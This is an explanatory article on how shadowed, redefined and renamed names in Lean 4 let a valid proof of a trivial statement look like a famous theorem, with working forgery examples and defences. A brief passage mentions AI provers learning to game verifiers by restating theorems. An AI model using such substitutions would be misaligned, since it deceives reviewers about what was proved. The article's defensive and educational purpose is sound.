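# Shadowed and redefined names that make a proved theorem look like a familiar one

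## What a proof assistant proves and what a reader sees

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking that each proof follows the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants on long or disputed arguments, and engineers use them to verify hardware and software. Lean 4 has become the usual choice for AI systems that write proofs. Its main library, Mathlib, contains over 250,000 theorems, according to *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a cloud service that checks Lean proofs. Older proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, HOL Light and Agda.

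The program that does the final checking is small, and there are good reasons to trust it. It establishes that a proof fits a formal statement, but it cannot test whether the words in that statement mean what a mathematician would take them to mean. So the author of a file can give a new object a famous name and correctly prove something easy about it, and the result will read like a famous theorem.

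### From typed text to kernel term

Here is a complete Lean file.

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = n + n := rfl
```

The `def` line defines a function on the natural numbers. The `theorem` line states a fact about that function and gives the proof after the `:=`. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

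Lean works through a file one command at a time, and the project's manual sets out the stages in The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator expands any macros in the tree (a macro rewrites one piece of syntax into another) and translates the result into a fully explicit term of Lean's core logic. Then the kernel, a small type checker, tests that term against the rules of the logic. For `double_eq`, the elaborator hands the kernel this statement:

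```lean
∀ (n : Nat),
  @Eq Nat (double n)
    (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) n n)
```

The elaborator replaces most of the typed text. It turns the equals sign into `Eq` and adds the type of the two things being compared. It turns the plus sign into `HAdd.hAdd` with six arguments, of which the author typed two and the elaborator worked out the other four.

Most of the words in that term are constants. A constant is a declared object (a definition, type, theorem or axiom) that Lean stores under a unique full name; the `def` line creates the constant `double`. People rarely type long full names. For example, after the command `open Real`, a file can use `sqrt` for `Real.sqrt`, Mathlib's square root on the real numbers. The prefix `Real` is a namespace, a label that groups constants. When the elaborator processes a short name, it uses Lean's lookup rules to pick a constant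 and writes that constant's full name into the term. It can only pick from the environment, which is the stock of all constants available at that point in the file, including imported ones. The environment contains `double` only after the `def` line.

Operators need another step because `+` means something different for integers than for matrices. Lean handles this with type classes and instances. A type class is an interface, such as `Add`, which requires one operation that combines two elements of a type. An instance is a registered object that supplies the operation for a particular type, as `instAddNat` supplies ordinary addition for the natural numbers. The elaborator searches for a suitable instance and inserts it. The person who typed `+` doesn't see which instance it chose unless they have Lean print the full term.

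When the kernel starts work, every name in the statement already refers to something specific. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to build their own checkers, describes what happens next. A term refers to an earlier declaration by its stored name, and the kernel looks that name up in the environment. To check a theorem, the kernel computes what the proof proves and compares this with the declared statement, unfolding definitions where it has to. In the example, the proof establishes `double n = double n`. The kernel looks up the definition stored under `double`, finds `n + n`, and accepts the proof.

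None of this depends on whether "double" is a good name for the function. The kernel does treat a few constants specially. It hard-codes the types of the constants that build quotients and requires a proper definition of `Eq` to go with them, but it has no similar check for the concept of a prime number.

A theorem's meaning depends on the lines above it. According to the Lean Language Reference, a command may add definitions, extend the syntax, or change which names work without their prefix, and Lean parses and elaborates the next command in that changed state. The same characters can therefore produce different terms on lines 10 and 400 of a file.

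### Four conditions

The smallest example of the trick takes two lines.

```lean
def Prime (n : Nat) : Prop := n = n

theorem every_number_is_prime (n : Nat) : Prime n := Eq.refl n
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, so the `def` line makes "n is prime" an abbreviation for "n equals n". The theorem therefore means that every natural number equals itself, which `Eq.refl n` proves. It implies `Prime 4`. Lean compiles the file without errors, and if a reader asks it to display the theorem, it prints `Prime n`.

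Nobody would fall for this in a file of two lines. In a project of some thousands of lines, with the definition in one file and the theorem in another, it gets a good deal easier. (The toy only works as written if the file does not import Mathlib. Mathlib already has a constant with the full name `Prime`, and Lean refuses a second constant under a full name already in use. An author who wants Mathlib as well can put the new definition in a namespace.)

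A theorem belongs to the subject of these pages when four things hold:

1. The text of its statement looks standard.
2. At least one name or operator in that text refers to an object that the file's author made, where a reader would expect the usual one.
3. The proof of the resulting statement is valid.
4. The proof uses no axiom beyond the usual ones.

Lean's usual axioms are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, and for the toy theorem it lists none.

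The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of advice for people who think they have proved something in Lean, warns that a user can override the natural numbers or their basic operations and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. This would take little work. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2. If the user redefines powers to always equal 1, the inequality becomes 1 + 1 ≠ 1. The same page mentions a user who writes some complicated formula and calls it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Proving that formula would not prove the Riemann hypothesis unless the formula correctly expresses it.

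### Pollack's two questions

The problem is older than Lean. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined giving someone computer files said to contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He asked how the recipient could come to believe this, and split the problem into two parts.

The question "Is it a theorem?" is about whether the files contain a genuine derivation in the stated logic. A machine can answer this formal question. Pollack advised running the derivation through a simple independent checker, short enough for a person to read and understand. Lean's kernel and its independent reimplementations follow the same idea.

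The question "What theorem is it?" is whether the derived formula is really Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack argued that no machine can settle this because Fermat's Last Theorem is informal, existing as an understanding among mathematicians rather than as a string of symbols. In his abstract, he writes that the question "has no technical answer".

The toy file's proof is valid, but it proves only that every number equals itself, which is not what the theorem appears to say. All the substitutions in Lean and the other systems follow this pattern, so a better checker does not help on its own.

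Pollack also specified exactly what a sceptical reader has to read, namely the list of assumptions, the statement, and every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions (the statement dependencies). The reader can skip the proof, along with any lemma or definition that only the proof uses. For `every_number_is_prime`, the statement dependencies are `Nat`, `Prime` and the equality inside `Prime`, and a reader can see the trick at a glance. For the Riemann Hypothesis, they include a long chain of definitions in complex analysis.

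This reading seems harder for a stranger's file than Pollack thought. He considered it no harder than the matching part of believing an ordinary journal proof. A mathematician who sees the word "prime" in a journal does not need to look it up, because an author who used it for something else would have to say so. In a Lean file, the new definition may be in an import that nobody opens. Pollack did see part of the difficulty. He noted that ordinary mathematics does not redefine the natural numbers for each new theorem, and that formal mathematics would need shared libraries whose definitions many people had examined. Mathlib is now such a library, and it includes statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis that its maintainers have checked, but its definitions only help a reader if the names in the theorem's statement refer to them.

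Pollack's 1997 paper also raised a concern about the gap between the text a person reads and the tree a proof assistant checks. If the reader does not understand how the text maps to the tree, Pollack wrote, the checker's verdict is worthless, however reliable its core. He wanted every proof assistant to have an official syntax that is simple to parse and print. Lean went far in the other direction by letting any file extend its syntax. *Type Checking in Lean 4* acknowledges that a minimal checker does not protect against declarations that are logically sound but designed to mislead people, such as a changed definition deep in the dependencies, where no referee will look. Software could in principle guard against this, but according to the guide, the popularity of custom syntax among Lean users will probably make that harder, and the problem is still somewhat open.

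### Kernel bugs, added axioms and honest mistakes

Three other things can put a worthless "theorem" in front of a reader, and they call for different remedies.

A kernel bug is a failure on Pollack's first question: the checker accepts something that is not a derivation. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports a serious one. The kernel handled certain nested inductive types incompletely, so a malicious program inside a file could get it to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's statement with no proof, from which every other statement follows. Ramana Kumar found the bug, which worked even against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for suspicious proofs. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug, though Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. The developers fixed the kernel.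 No such fix exists for `every_number_is_prime`, because the kernel treated it correctly and independent checkers would agree with the verdict.

*Type Checking in Lean 4* says that a correct checker limited to the three usual axioms should never accept a proof of the `False` defined in the prelude, the file of basic definitions that comes with Lean. This guarantee doesn't cover a different `False` that a file defines inside a namespace. If the file defines it to mean `0 = 0` and proves it, the guarantee still holds, but the reader sees what looks like a proof of the prelude's `False`.

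An added axiom is easier to catch than a shadowed or redefined name. Lean lets a file declare any statement as an axiom, true or not, but the axiom report lists it, along with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, which also counts as an axiom. The toy file adds no axioms, so its report is as clean as that of a theorem whose names have their usual meanings. The Lean community's guidelines therefore have one item on axioms and another on whether the work proves what its author claims.

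Honest mistakes are the problem most similar to this trick. Typically, every name refers to the library's object, but the author has combined the names wrongly. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so `2 - 3` equals `0`, and someone who forgets this can easily state a different theorem from the one they intended. Lean users call this misformalization. In a discussion that Rute (2025) opened under the title *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, the Lean user Boris Alexeev called it the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Another participant, Niels Voss, described how the trick works, noting that a Lean file mixes statements with proofs and other untrusted code, and that this code can affect a statement, for instance by redefining addition on the natural numbers.

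The border between the two is not sharp. A beginner who writes a private definition of `Prime` and accidentally counts 1 as prime meets all four conditions without meaning any harm. Whether the error is accidental or deliberate, the kernel gives the same result, and the reader has to do the same reading to notice it. Intent does affect how thoroughly the reader should check.

### Honest and malicious proof attempts

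The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, even bugs in the programs that helped construct the proof, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. The manual describes malicious code as code written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

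That may sound harsh on a program with no real intentions, and the manual does not argue for it. Timothy Chow offered probably the best defence in the discussion that Rute started. He distinguished several levels of adversary, including an AI model that is not malicious but is good at sounding convincing and at finding subtle bugs to exploit. Training can push a model in that direction. Xin and colleagues warn that a verifier that accepts restated theorems during training will teach the model to game its reward. A substitution looks the same to a referee whether a model stumbled on it or a swindler planned it.

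The Lean Language Reference also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, which is very nearly Pollack's division. In the most basic check it describes, the editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem when its proof succeeds. The tick means that Lean elaborated the statement using the syntax and instances defined in the current file and its imports, and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. The toy theorem meets both conditions, so it gets the tick. The manual adds that the tick is meaningful only to someone who already believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning, and it attaches the same caveat to the next two checks, one of which is the axiom report. For a seriously malicious proof, it recommends that someone other than the prover write the statement, in a file that the prover cannot modify.

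## Familiar short names that point to new constants in Lean

Defining the toy `Prime` after the line `namespace Demo` makes its full name `Demo.Prime`, so a file can use both it and Mathlib's `Prime`. The short name `Prime` in a theorem could then refer to either one, and Lean's lookup rules determine which.

### The lookup order

The Lean Language Reference's *Identifiers* ranks the places where the elaborator looks for a name. It stops at the first place that has a match:

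1. Local variables, such as a theorem's own arguments, starting with the innermost.
2. Auxiliary definitions inside the current declaration.
3. Section variables, which a `variable` command declares for a stretch of the file.
4. Enclosing namespaces, from the inside out.
5. The root (names with no prefix at all) together with every namespace that the file has opened.

Lean gives a root name no precedence over an opened one. *Interacting with Lean*, a chapter of the official tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, defines `add` in the root, opens two namespaces that each contain another `add`, and notes that a bare `add` is then ambiguous between all three. The manual's list is unclear on this point. It could mean that the root name takes precedence, since an empty prefix is arguably the outermost enclosing namespace.

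A name from an enclosing namespace takes precedence over one from an opened namespace, and Lean shows no message. In one of the manual's examples, `A.x` and `B.x` both exist, and the file opens `A` inside the namespace `B.C`. Lean resolves `x` to `B.x`, even though the `open A` line is closer to the use of `x`.

Lean gives equal priority to names from the root namespace and from opened namespaces. If several match, the elaborator tries all of them. If exactly one gives a well-typed expression, Lean uses it, again without a message. If more than one does, Lean reports an error. In the tutorial's example, `add "hello" "world"` means `String.add` and `add true false` means `Bool.add`, because only one candidate is well typed in each case.

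Fischer (2024), in *Opening namespace causes ambiguity*, ran into this difference while using his own logic lemmas, which he had written in a namespace `MyLogic`. After `open MyLogic`, the name `or_assoc` was ambiguous between his version and the library's. He asked how to hide the library's version, and one person who replied doubted that this was possible. Fischer then noticed that the error disappeared if he wrote `namespace MyLogic` instead of `open MyLogic`. A forger also wants to hide the library's version, so the fake `Prime` works best when the theorem is inside the namespace too. With `open Demo`, both meanings of `Prime n` would fit and Lean would report an ambiguity.

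### The square root that returns its input

Xin and colleagues print a small complete case in their paper on AXLE, the proof-checking service:

```lean
namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
end hack

section
open hack
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
end
```

Here `sqrt` means `hack.sqrt`, which returns its input. The kernel unfolds `hack.sqrt 4` to `4`, and `rfl` finishes the proof. The theorem looks absurd if you read `sqrt` as the real square root, because the real square root of 4 is 2.

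Whether this compiles depends on the top of the file, which the paper doesn't print. The file has to import the real numbers, or `ℝ` is undefined. `import Mathlib` does that, and it is the usual header on AXLE, which by default replaces a submission's own imports. The Lean Language Reference says that importing a file does not change which namespaces are open, so the import does not make `sqrt` mean `Real.sqrt`, and `sqrt` can refer only to `hack.sqrt`.

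The header must also leave out `open Real`. With that line, `sqrt` could mean either `Real.sqrt` or `hack.sqrt`. Both take a real number and return one, so by the documented rule Lean would reject the statement as ambiguous. Lean determines what a theorem states before it runs the proof, so it wouldn't help that `rfl` proves only one of the two readings.

This is a weak obstacle. The author can move the theorem into the namespace:

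```lean
import Mathlib
open Real

namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
theorem _root_.impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := rfl
end hack
```

No published source shows this version being run, but the result follows from Lean's lookup order, which searches the enclosing namespace `hack` before anything that `open Real` brings in. The prefix `_root_` puts the theorem in the root namespace, so its full name is `impossible`, not `hack.impossible`. The Lean Language Reference's *Namespaces and Sections* uses the same prefix to define a function for cold drinks from inside a namespace for hot ones.

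In a long file the `namespace` line may be thousands of lines above the theorem. The matching `end` is optional at the end of a file, so one line near the top can apply to everything below it.

The author may not even need a `namespace` line. According to Theorem Proving in Lean 4, Lean treats a definition with a dotted name, such as `def Foo.bar`, as shorthand for a `namespace Foo` block around `def bar`. The same should hold for theorems. If someone writes `theorem hack.impossible : sqrt 4 = 4` in the root namespace, Lean would look up `sqrt` inside `hack`, though most readers would assume the prefix only organizes theorem names.

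A fake `sqrt` can also avoid the ambiguity error if its type differs from that of `Real.sqrt`. Suppose the fake works on complex numbers and the theorem is about `sqrt (4 : ℂ)`. `Real.sqrt` doesn't accept a complex number, so Lean uses the fake and reports no ambiguity error, even with both `open Real` and `open hack` in effect.

### Namespaces that capture full names

Inside a namespace, even the longer name `Real.sqrt` can refer to a new constant. Lean looks up dotted names in the same order as short ones, so if the file is inside `namespace Paper` and a constant `Paper.Real.sqrt` exists, then `Real.sqrt` means `Paper.Real.sqrt`.

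The `open` command has a similar weakness. In *open is confused*, Lau (2025) declared a theorem `Nat.my_test` inside a namespace `Foo`, which created a new namespace `Foo.Nat`. After that, `open Nat` opened only `Foo.Nat`, so a lemma from the ordinary `Nat` became an unknown identifier. Several experienced users found this odd. The documentation for Lean's name-resolution code describes a search that can return several namespaces, including one that matches the name exactly, but Kyle Miller ran that search on Lau's example and got only `Foo.Nat`.

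Lau's example broke an honest proof, but someone could use the same behaviour to hide a substitution:

```lean
import Mathlib

namespace Paper
def Real.sqrt (r : ℝ) := r

open Real in
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := rfl
end Paper
```

With `open Real` above the theorem, `sqrt` now appears to be the real square root. If `open Real` behaves as `open Nat` did for Lau in July 2025, it opens only `Paper.Real`, and Lean accepts the theorem. A Lean version that opened both `Paper.Real` and the root `Real` would report an ambiguity. The author could then write `Real.sqrt 4 = 4`, which relies only on the documented precedence of enclosing namespaces.

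### A False with a proof

To refute a statement `P` in Lean, one proves `P → False`. An author can declare a second `False` that does have a proof:

```lean
namespace Demo

inductive False : Prop where
  | intro

theorem refuted (P : Prop) : P → False :=
  fun _ => False.intro

end Demo
```

An inductive declaration lists the ways to build an object, which Lean calls constructors. The original `False` has no constructors, so nobody can prove it. `Demo.False` has one, `intro`, which needs no input, so it is as easy to prove as `True`. Because of the lookup order, `False` inside the namespace means `Demo.False`, and the theorem proves only that every `P` implies something trivially true. But it looks like a refutation of every `P`, so someone could set `P` to the Riemann Hypothesis and present the result as a disproof.

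The fake stops working if the author writes the statement in the usual notation:

```lean
theorem refuted' (P : Prop) : ¬P :=
  fun _ => False.intro
```

Even inside `Demo`, Lean should reject this with a type error. The symbol `¬` stands for the constant `Not`, and the core library defines `Not P` as `P → False`. The `False` in that definition still refers to the original constant, but the proof produces a term of type `Demo.False`. If Lean accepted the proof, taking `P` to be `True` would give a real contradiction.

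### Why notation keeps its meaning

`¬P` means `Not P`, and the definition of `Not` is a finished kernel term with full names in it, so no later namespace can change what those names refer to. Mathlib's existing definitions have the same protection, so a file that shadows `Prime` does not alter any library theorem about primes.

The equals sign also keeps its meaning inside a namespace that contains its own `Eq`. A notation is a rule for replacing symbols with an expression. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 shows the rule for equality, `infix:50 " = " => Eq`, which turns `a = b` into `Eq a b`. Lean works out what `Eq` refers to when it processes the notation and attaches the answer to the name, instead of looking it up afresh each time the symbol is used. The Lean Language Reference lists these "pre-resolved names" among the things that affect lookup.

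So a namespace can change what a name means when a file's author types it, but not when an existing notation expands to it. Defining `Demo.Not` would change the meaning of `Not P` but not of `¬P`. Similarly, `Demo.Eq` would not affect `a = b`, and `Demo.Nat` would not affect `ℕ`, Mathlib's symbol for `Nat`. Mathlib also has a symbol for the square root, so `hack.sqrt` would have had no effect if Xin and colleagues had written `√4 = 4` in their example.

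This leaves statements in research mathematics more exposed than those in school arithmetic. A statement about continuous functions, prime ideals or elliptic curves refers to these concepts by name, whereas `∀ a b : ℕ, a + b = b + a` consists almost entirely of symbols.

The protection applies to notation that a library declared before the file began. A notation that the file declares after its fake `False`, in the same namespace, refers to the fake. A file can also declare a new notation that overlaps with a standard one. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 has a startling example:

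```lean
notation:65 a " + " b:66 " + " c:66 => a + b - c
```

After this line, `1 + 2 + 3` evaluates to 0. Lean uses the notation that matches the longest piece of text, so a rule for two plus signs takes precedence over the ordinary rule for one. The expression `1 + 2` still equals 3, so a quick test of addition would not reveal the problem.

If two notations match the same text, Lean tries both and reports an error unless exactly one has the right type. A second rule for `¬` would therefore normally cause an error. But an author can avoid this by giving the new syntax a higher priority, as Xin and colleagues do in another example, so readers can't rely on an error to reveal the second rule.

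A line such as `notation "RiemannHypothesis" => True` should turn the whole word `RiemannHypothesis` into a symbol for `True`. Unlike an `open` command, an ordinary notation stays active in files that import the file that declares it.

### A substitute for the natural numbers

A fake `Nat` takes more work than a fake `False`, because people rarely mention numbers without doing something to them. The declaration itself is easy:

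```lean
namespace Demo

inductive Nat where
  | zero

theorem all_equal (m n : Nat) : m = n := by
  cases m; cases n; rfl
```

This `Nat` has one element, so any two of its elements are equal. But the statement `n = 0` would fail here, because Lean wouldn't know what `0` means in the new type. A numeral in Lean is not simply a number. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 prints the explicit form of an ordinary `2`, in which a function called `OfNat.ofNat` takes the type `Nat`, the raw literal 2 and an instance that explains how to read literals in that type. `Demo.Nat` has no such instance until the author supplies one:

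```lean
instance (k : _root_.Nat) : OfNat Nat k where
  ofNat := .zero

theorem two_eq_three : (2 : Nat) = 3 := rfl

end Demo
```

The instance maps every literal to `zero`, so 2 and 3 are the same object and `rfl` proves them equal. The first line needs `_root_.Nat` because raw literals have the original type, and a bare `Nat` now refers to the fake type.

The proof also needs the annotation `(2 : Nat)`. Without it, Lean reads both numerals as ordinary natural numbers by default, and the proof fails. It also fails with `ℕ` in place of `Nat`, because `ℕ` still refers to the original `Nat`.

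Each further operation needs another instance. To state Fermat's Last Theorem over `Demo.Nat`, the author would have to supply addition, powers and an ordering as well as numerals. Library functions don't carry over either. `Demo.Nat.gcd` does not exist, so `Nat.gcd` inside the namespace falls back to the original function, which does not accept elements of the fake type. The substitution is still possible, but it requires odd declarations that a reader could notice. A forger with a particular theorem in mind would probably find it easier to leave `Nat` alone and redefine one word that the theorem uses.

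### Renaming, exporting and aliases

The fakes so far all have definitions that a text search for the familiar name would find. The `open` command lets an author avoid that:

```lean
namespace Aux
def bound (r : ℝ) := r
end Aux

open Aux renaming bound → sqrt
```

After the renaming, `sqrt` means `Aux.bound`, even though the file contains no `def sqrt`. Lean gives the renamed constant the same priority as other opened names, so `open Real` would bring back the ambiguity error. The author can prevent that with `open Real hiding sqrt`, which opens everything in `Real` except the square root. A reader who skims that line sees `Real` and `sqrt` together and may take `sqrt` to mean the real square root.

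A file can also give a familiar name to a different library function. After `import Mathlib` and `open Real renaming sin → cos`, the statement `cos 0 = 0` is about the library's sine function, and Mathlib's lemma that sin 0 = 0 proves it. Strictly, this falls outside the four conditions, because the file's author made no new object. It still matters because an audit that checks only for new definitions among the statement dependencies would miss it.

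An `open` command lasts until the end of its section, namespace or file, but an `export` command can also affect other files. If an imported file contains `export hack (sqrt)` in the root namespace, then `sqrt` means `hack.sqrt` in every file that imports it, directly or through other files, unless another candidate takes precedence or clashes with it. The file with the theorem needs neither an `open` nor a `namespace` line. Lean's standard library has legitimate uses for `export`, such as letting people write `some` for `Option.some`. The Lean Language Reference explains that an exported name is only an alias, which the elaborator replaces with the original full name, so the alias does not appear in the term the kernel checks.

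Lean's `alias` command is easy to confuse with `export`, but `alias` creates a new constant whose definition is the old one, while `export` creates no new constant. If an author writes `alias cos := Real.sin` inside `namespace Demo`, a theorem that uses the short name depends on the constant `Demo.cos`. Someone who lists the statement's dependencies will see `Demo.cos` and can unfold it to reach `Real.sin`.

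### Private and protected constants

A `private` constant can be used by name only within its own file, but there it can shadow a library name just as a public constant can. Lean stores it under an altered full name that includes the name of the file's module. In another example from Xin and colleagues, a private `castForm` in the namespace `Paper` becomes `_private.Submission.0.Paper.castForm`. The public theorem `Paper.main` uses this function in its statement. Someone who imports the theorem can cite it by name, but if they type `castForm` in their own file, Lean won't resolve it to the private constant.

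Marking a constant `protected` prevents its short name from referring to it, both inside its namespace and after a file opens that namespace. For example, `protected def Foo.bar` remains `Foo.bar` after `open Foo`, and a protected `hack.sqrt` would not change what `sqrt` means. Library authors use the keyword to stop common names from colliding. It doesn't stop a forger, who will leave it out. It can even help a forger, because opening the namespace of a protected library constant doesn't bring in its short name, so there is no ambiguity error to expose a fake with that name.

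### Writing names from the root

The prefix `_root_` fixes a captured name by making Lean look it up from the root namespace. In an example from The Lean Language Reference, the root namespace defines `color` as "yellow" and the namespace `Forest` defines it as "green". Inside `Forest`, `color` is "green" and `_root_.color` is "yellow". Similarly, `_root_.Real.sqrt 4 = 4` would refer to Mathlib's square root even inside `namespace Paper`, and Lau's lemma became accessible again when another user wrote `open _root_.Nat`.

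Baliuka (2023), in *Cheating detection in Lean?*, imagined a swindler who hands over a short file that imports Mathlib and a huge file called `EvilStuff`, and then proves `RiemannHypothesis` in one line. He suggested guarding against a redefinition by writing the explicit Mathlib namespace in front of the name. The idea is sound, but the correct form is `_root_.RiemannHypothesis`, because Mathlib defines `RiemannHypothesis` in the root namespace. Its file is in a folder called `Mathlib`, but Lean's namespaces don't depend on file names.

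Johan Commelin, a mathematician who replied to Baliuka, said that Lean would complain if `EvilStuff` tried to shadow Mathlib's definitions. Lean does reject a second constant with the same full name in files imported together, but it accepts `Evil.RiemannHypothesis` without an error or warning. Baliuka's short file is safe from `Evil.RiemannHypothesis` only because it contains no `namespace` or `open` line and because an `export` from `EvilStuff` would cause an ambiguity error. Baliuka also listed macros among the swindler's options and asked how anyone could detect them. Commelin's answer doesn't cover one such macro, the notation that turns the word `RiemannHypothesis` into `True`.

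In the same discussion, Jason Yuen declared a false axiom named `prοpext`, in which the "o" is the Greek letter omicron. The axiom report printed the name, which looked exactly like the standard axiom `propext`. Lean allows Greek letters in names, so a definition can use the same disguise without any axiom. A `RiemannHypοthesis` with an omicron could be defined in the root namespace alongside Mathlib's constant, and no prefix would help, because `_root_.RiemannHypοthesis` would still refer to the disguised definition. Yuen pointed out that this fools only people, since a computer easily distinguishes the two letters.

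## Replacing a library definition under its full name

Writing `_root_.RiemannHypothesis` fixes the full name that a statement uses, but not the definition that Lean has stored under that name. A file that doesn't import Mathlib's definition can store a different one there. This complete file does so with the prime numbers:

```lean
def Nat.Prime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n ≤ 2 ∧ ∀ m, m ∣ n → m = 1 ∨ m = n

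theorem no_large_primes (p : Nat) (h : Nat.Prime p) : p ≤ 2 := h.1
```

`Nat.Prime` is the full name of Mathlib's constant. The file's definition matches the usual textbook one, except that it has `n ≤ 2` instead of `2 ≤ n`. Only 1 and 2 satisfy it, so the theorem that no prime is greater than 2 is true under this definition. The file needs no `namespace` or `open` command, and Lean still displays `Nat.Prime` when set to print full names.

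### Why Lean rejects a second definition

Lean would reject the file if it began with `import Mathlib`, because an environment holds only one declaration per name. According to the developer documentation for `Lean.Environment`, Lean never overwrites an existing environment.

Lean's consistency depends on rejecting a second definition with the same full name. Kernel terms refer to constants by name, so replacing a definition would change the meaning of every earlier theorem about it. Suppose a file defines `c` as 0 and proves `c = 0`. If Lean then let the file redefine `c` as 1, the file could also prove `c = 1`, and the two theorems together would give 0 = 1.

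Lean can only check a new name against the names it has loaded, which come from the prelude, the file's imports and whatever those imports import in turn. Two files that don't import each other can define the same name differently, and both will compile. The Lean 3 mathlib commit *fix(tactic/assert_exists): avoid name collisions in linter declarations* dealt with a case of this. An earlier safeguard had checked whether a declaration already existed before adding it. This didn't solve the problem, because the duplicates were likely to come from two files that didn't import each other, and the collision appeared only when somebody imported both.

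Sullivan (2024), in *environment already contains '«term⊥»._cstage1' from Mathlib*, had the same trouble with a file with four imports. The file worked with either of the last two imports but not with both. One of those two imported only Mathlib's basic file on real numbers, and the other imported nothing. Sebastian Ullrich explained that Sullivan had redeclared a notation already in Mathlib, and suggested putting the redeclared notation in a namespace.

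Mathlib has had a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis since the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement, `RiemannHypothesis`, is about the zeros of another constant, `riemannZeta`. A forger can import the complex numbers but not the zeta function, which leaves both names free, then define `riemannZeta` as the function whose value is always 1 and copy Mathlib's definition of `RiemannHypothesis` letter for letter. The constant function has no zeros, so any claim about all of its zeros is true. Comparing the two definitions of `RiemannHypothesis` will not reveal the forgery.

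Something similar can happen without any attempt to deceive. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean formalization of an equivalence with the Riemann Hypothesis, verified without `sorry`. Five minutes later, Michael Rothgang replied, quoting a code comment that labelled its zeta function a stub (a placeholder).

### The EvilStuff file

In Baliuka's scenario from 2023, the judge of the swindler's proof never opens `EvilStuff` and reads only this short wrapper:

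```lean
import Mathlib
import EvilStuff

theorem proof_of_riemann_hyp : RiemannHypothesis := Evil.actual_proof
```

This was a thought experiment at the time. By December 2025, Rute had noticed that outsiders to mathematics, including hobbyists and cranks, were starting to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct.

Suppose `EvilStuff` doesn't import Mathlib's definition and declares its own `RiemannHypothesis` in the root namespace. If the wrapper doesn't start with `import Mathlib`, it compiles, and its theorem's statement uses the right full name. Adding that import as the first line makes Lean stop with an error, because it would have to load two definitions under the same name.

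Johan Commelin therefore told Baliuka to import both. His remedy also covers a swindler who avoids the clash by choosing a different name. If `EvilStuff` proves something called `Evil.RH`, the wrapper still states Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, so Lean accepts `Evil.actual_proof` only if the two statements unfold to the same thing. Otherwise someone has to derive Mathlib's version from `Evil.RH`. Commelin thought this should be easy if the swindler's version is right. If nobody can do it, he said, the `EvilStuff` authors "have more homework to do".

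The judge must import the part of Mathlib that defines the constant. `import Mathlib` loads everything, but the basic file on real numbers alone would not load the zeta function, so Lean would report no clash if a submission redefined it. The order of the imports doesn't matter, because Lean finds two definitions either way.

An import error can come from an honest mistake rather than fraud. Sanjaya (2024), in *Import error*, got one from two lines that imported only Mathlib files. The import failed because the environment already contained a certain constant, and the error message identified the file that had supplied it. Sanjaya had typed `Modeq` instead of `ModEq`, and his computer probably ignored the difference in capitals and loaded the same file twice.

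### What importing both files leaves open

Importing both does not protect against macros, as Baliuka saw, because `EvilStuff` can still supply the notation that turns the word `RiemannHypothesis` into `True`. Imports can also bring in instances that change what an operator means.

Eric Wieser raised the worse problem that `EvilStuff` can run C code when Lean imports it, and that code could interfere with the memory the kernel uses. A judge can't rely on Lean to report a clash if the suspect file can tamper with Lean. According to Lean's documentation for the import function, loading a file's environment extensions (extra data such as the list of lemmas for a tactic) may run code.

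The judge's copy of Mathlib might also be fake, and someone dishonest has more opportunity to cheat by sending a whole project folder than by sending a single file. Baliuka listed this possibility and suggested comparing a hash of the copy with the version on GitHub. Importing both files doesn't reveal the fake, because the environment contains only one `RiemannHypothesis`, in the correct file and under the correct name. According to the documentation for *Comparator*, Lean's official proof-comparison tool, users should control or trust the project's build configuration. They should download compiled Mathlib files only if they trust that nobody has put different definitions in them.

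Baliuka wanted to import only the proof, without any macros or definitions from `EvilStuff`, but Commelin didn't think Lean could do that. Jason Rute suggested writing the kernel terms to a file in Lean's export format, so that a separate checker could read them without running the macros. This avoids the macros but doesn't detect a replaced definition. The exported file has to include a definition of `RiemannHypothesis` because the proof depends on one, and a checker that reads only that file can't compare it with Mathlib's.

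### New names in old namespaces

Even with all of Mathlib imported, an author can add names that Mathlib lacks. According to Lean's *Source Files and Modules*, a chapter of the manual, a source file may add names to any namespace. That includes `Nat`:

```lean
import Mathlib

def Nat.IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := n = n

theorem all_prime (n : ℕ) : n.IsPrime := Eq.refl n
```

The name is free because Mathlib calls its own version `Nat.Prime`. The expression `n.IsPrime` uses dot notation, which Lean's *Function Application* calls generalized field notation. Lean works out the type of `n`, looks for `IsPrime` in the namespace with that type's name, finds `Nat.IsPrime` and passes `n` to it as an argument. This lookup depends on the type, so the file needs no `open` command. Writing `ℕ` doesn't help the reader spot the fake property, because the type is real.

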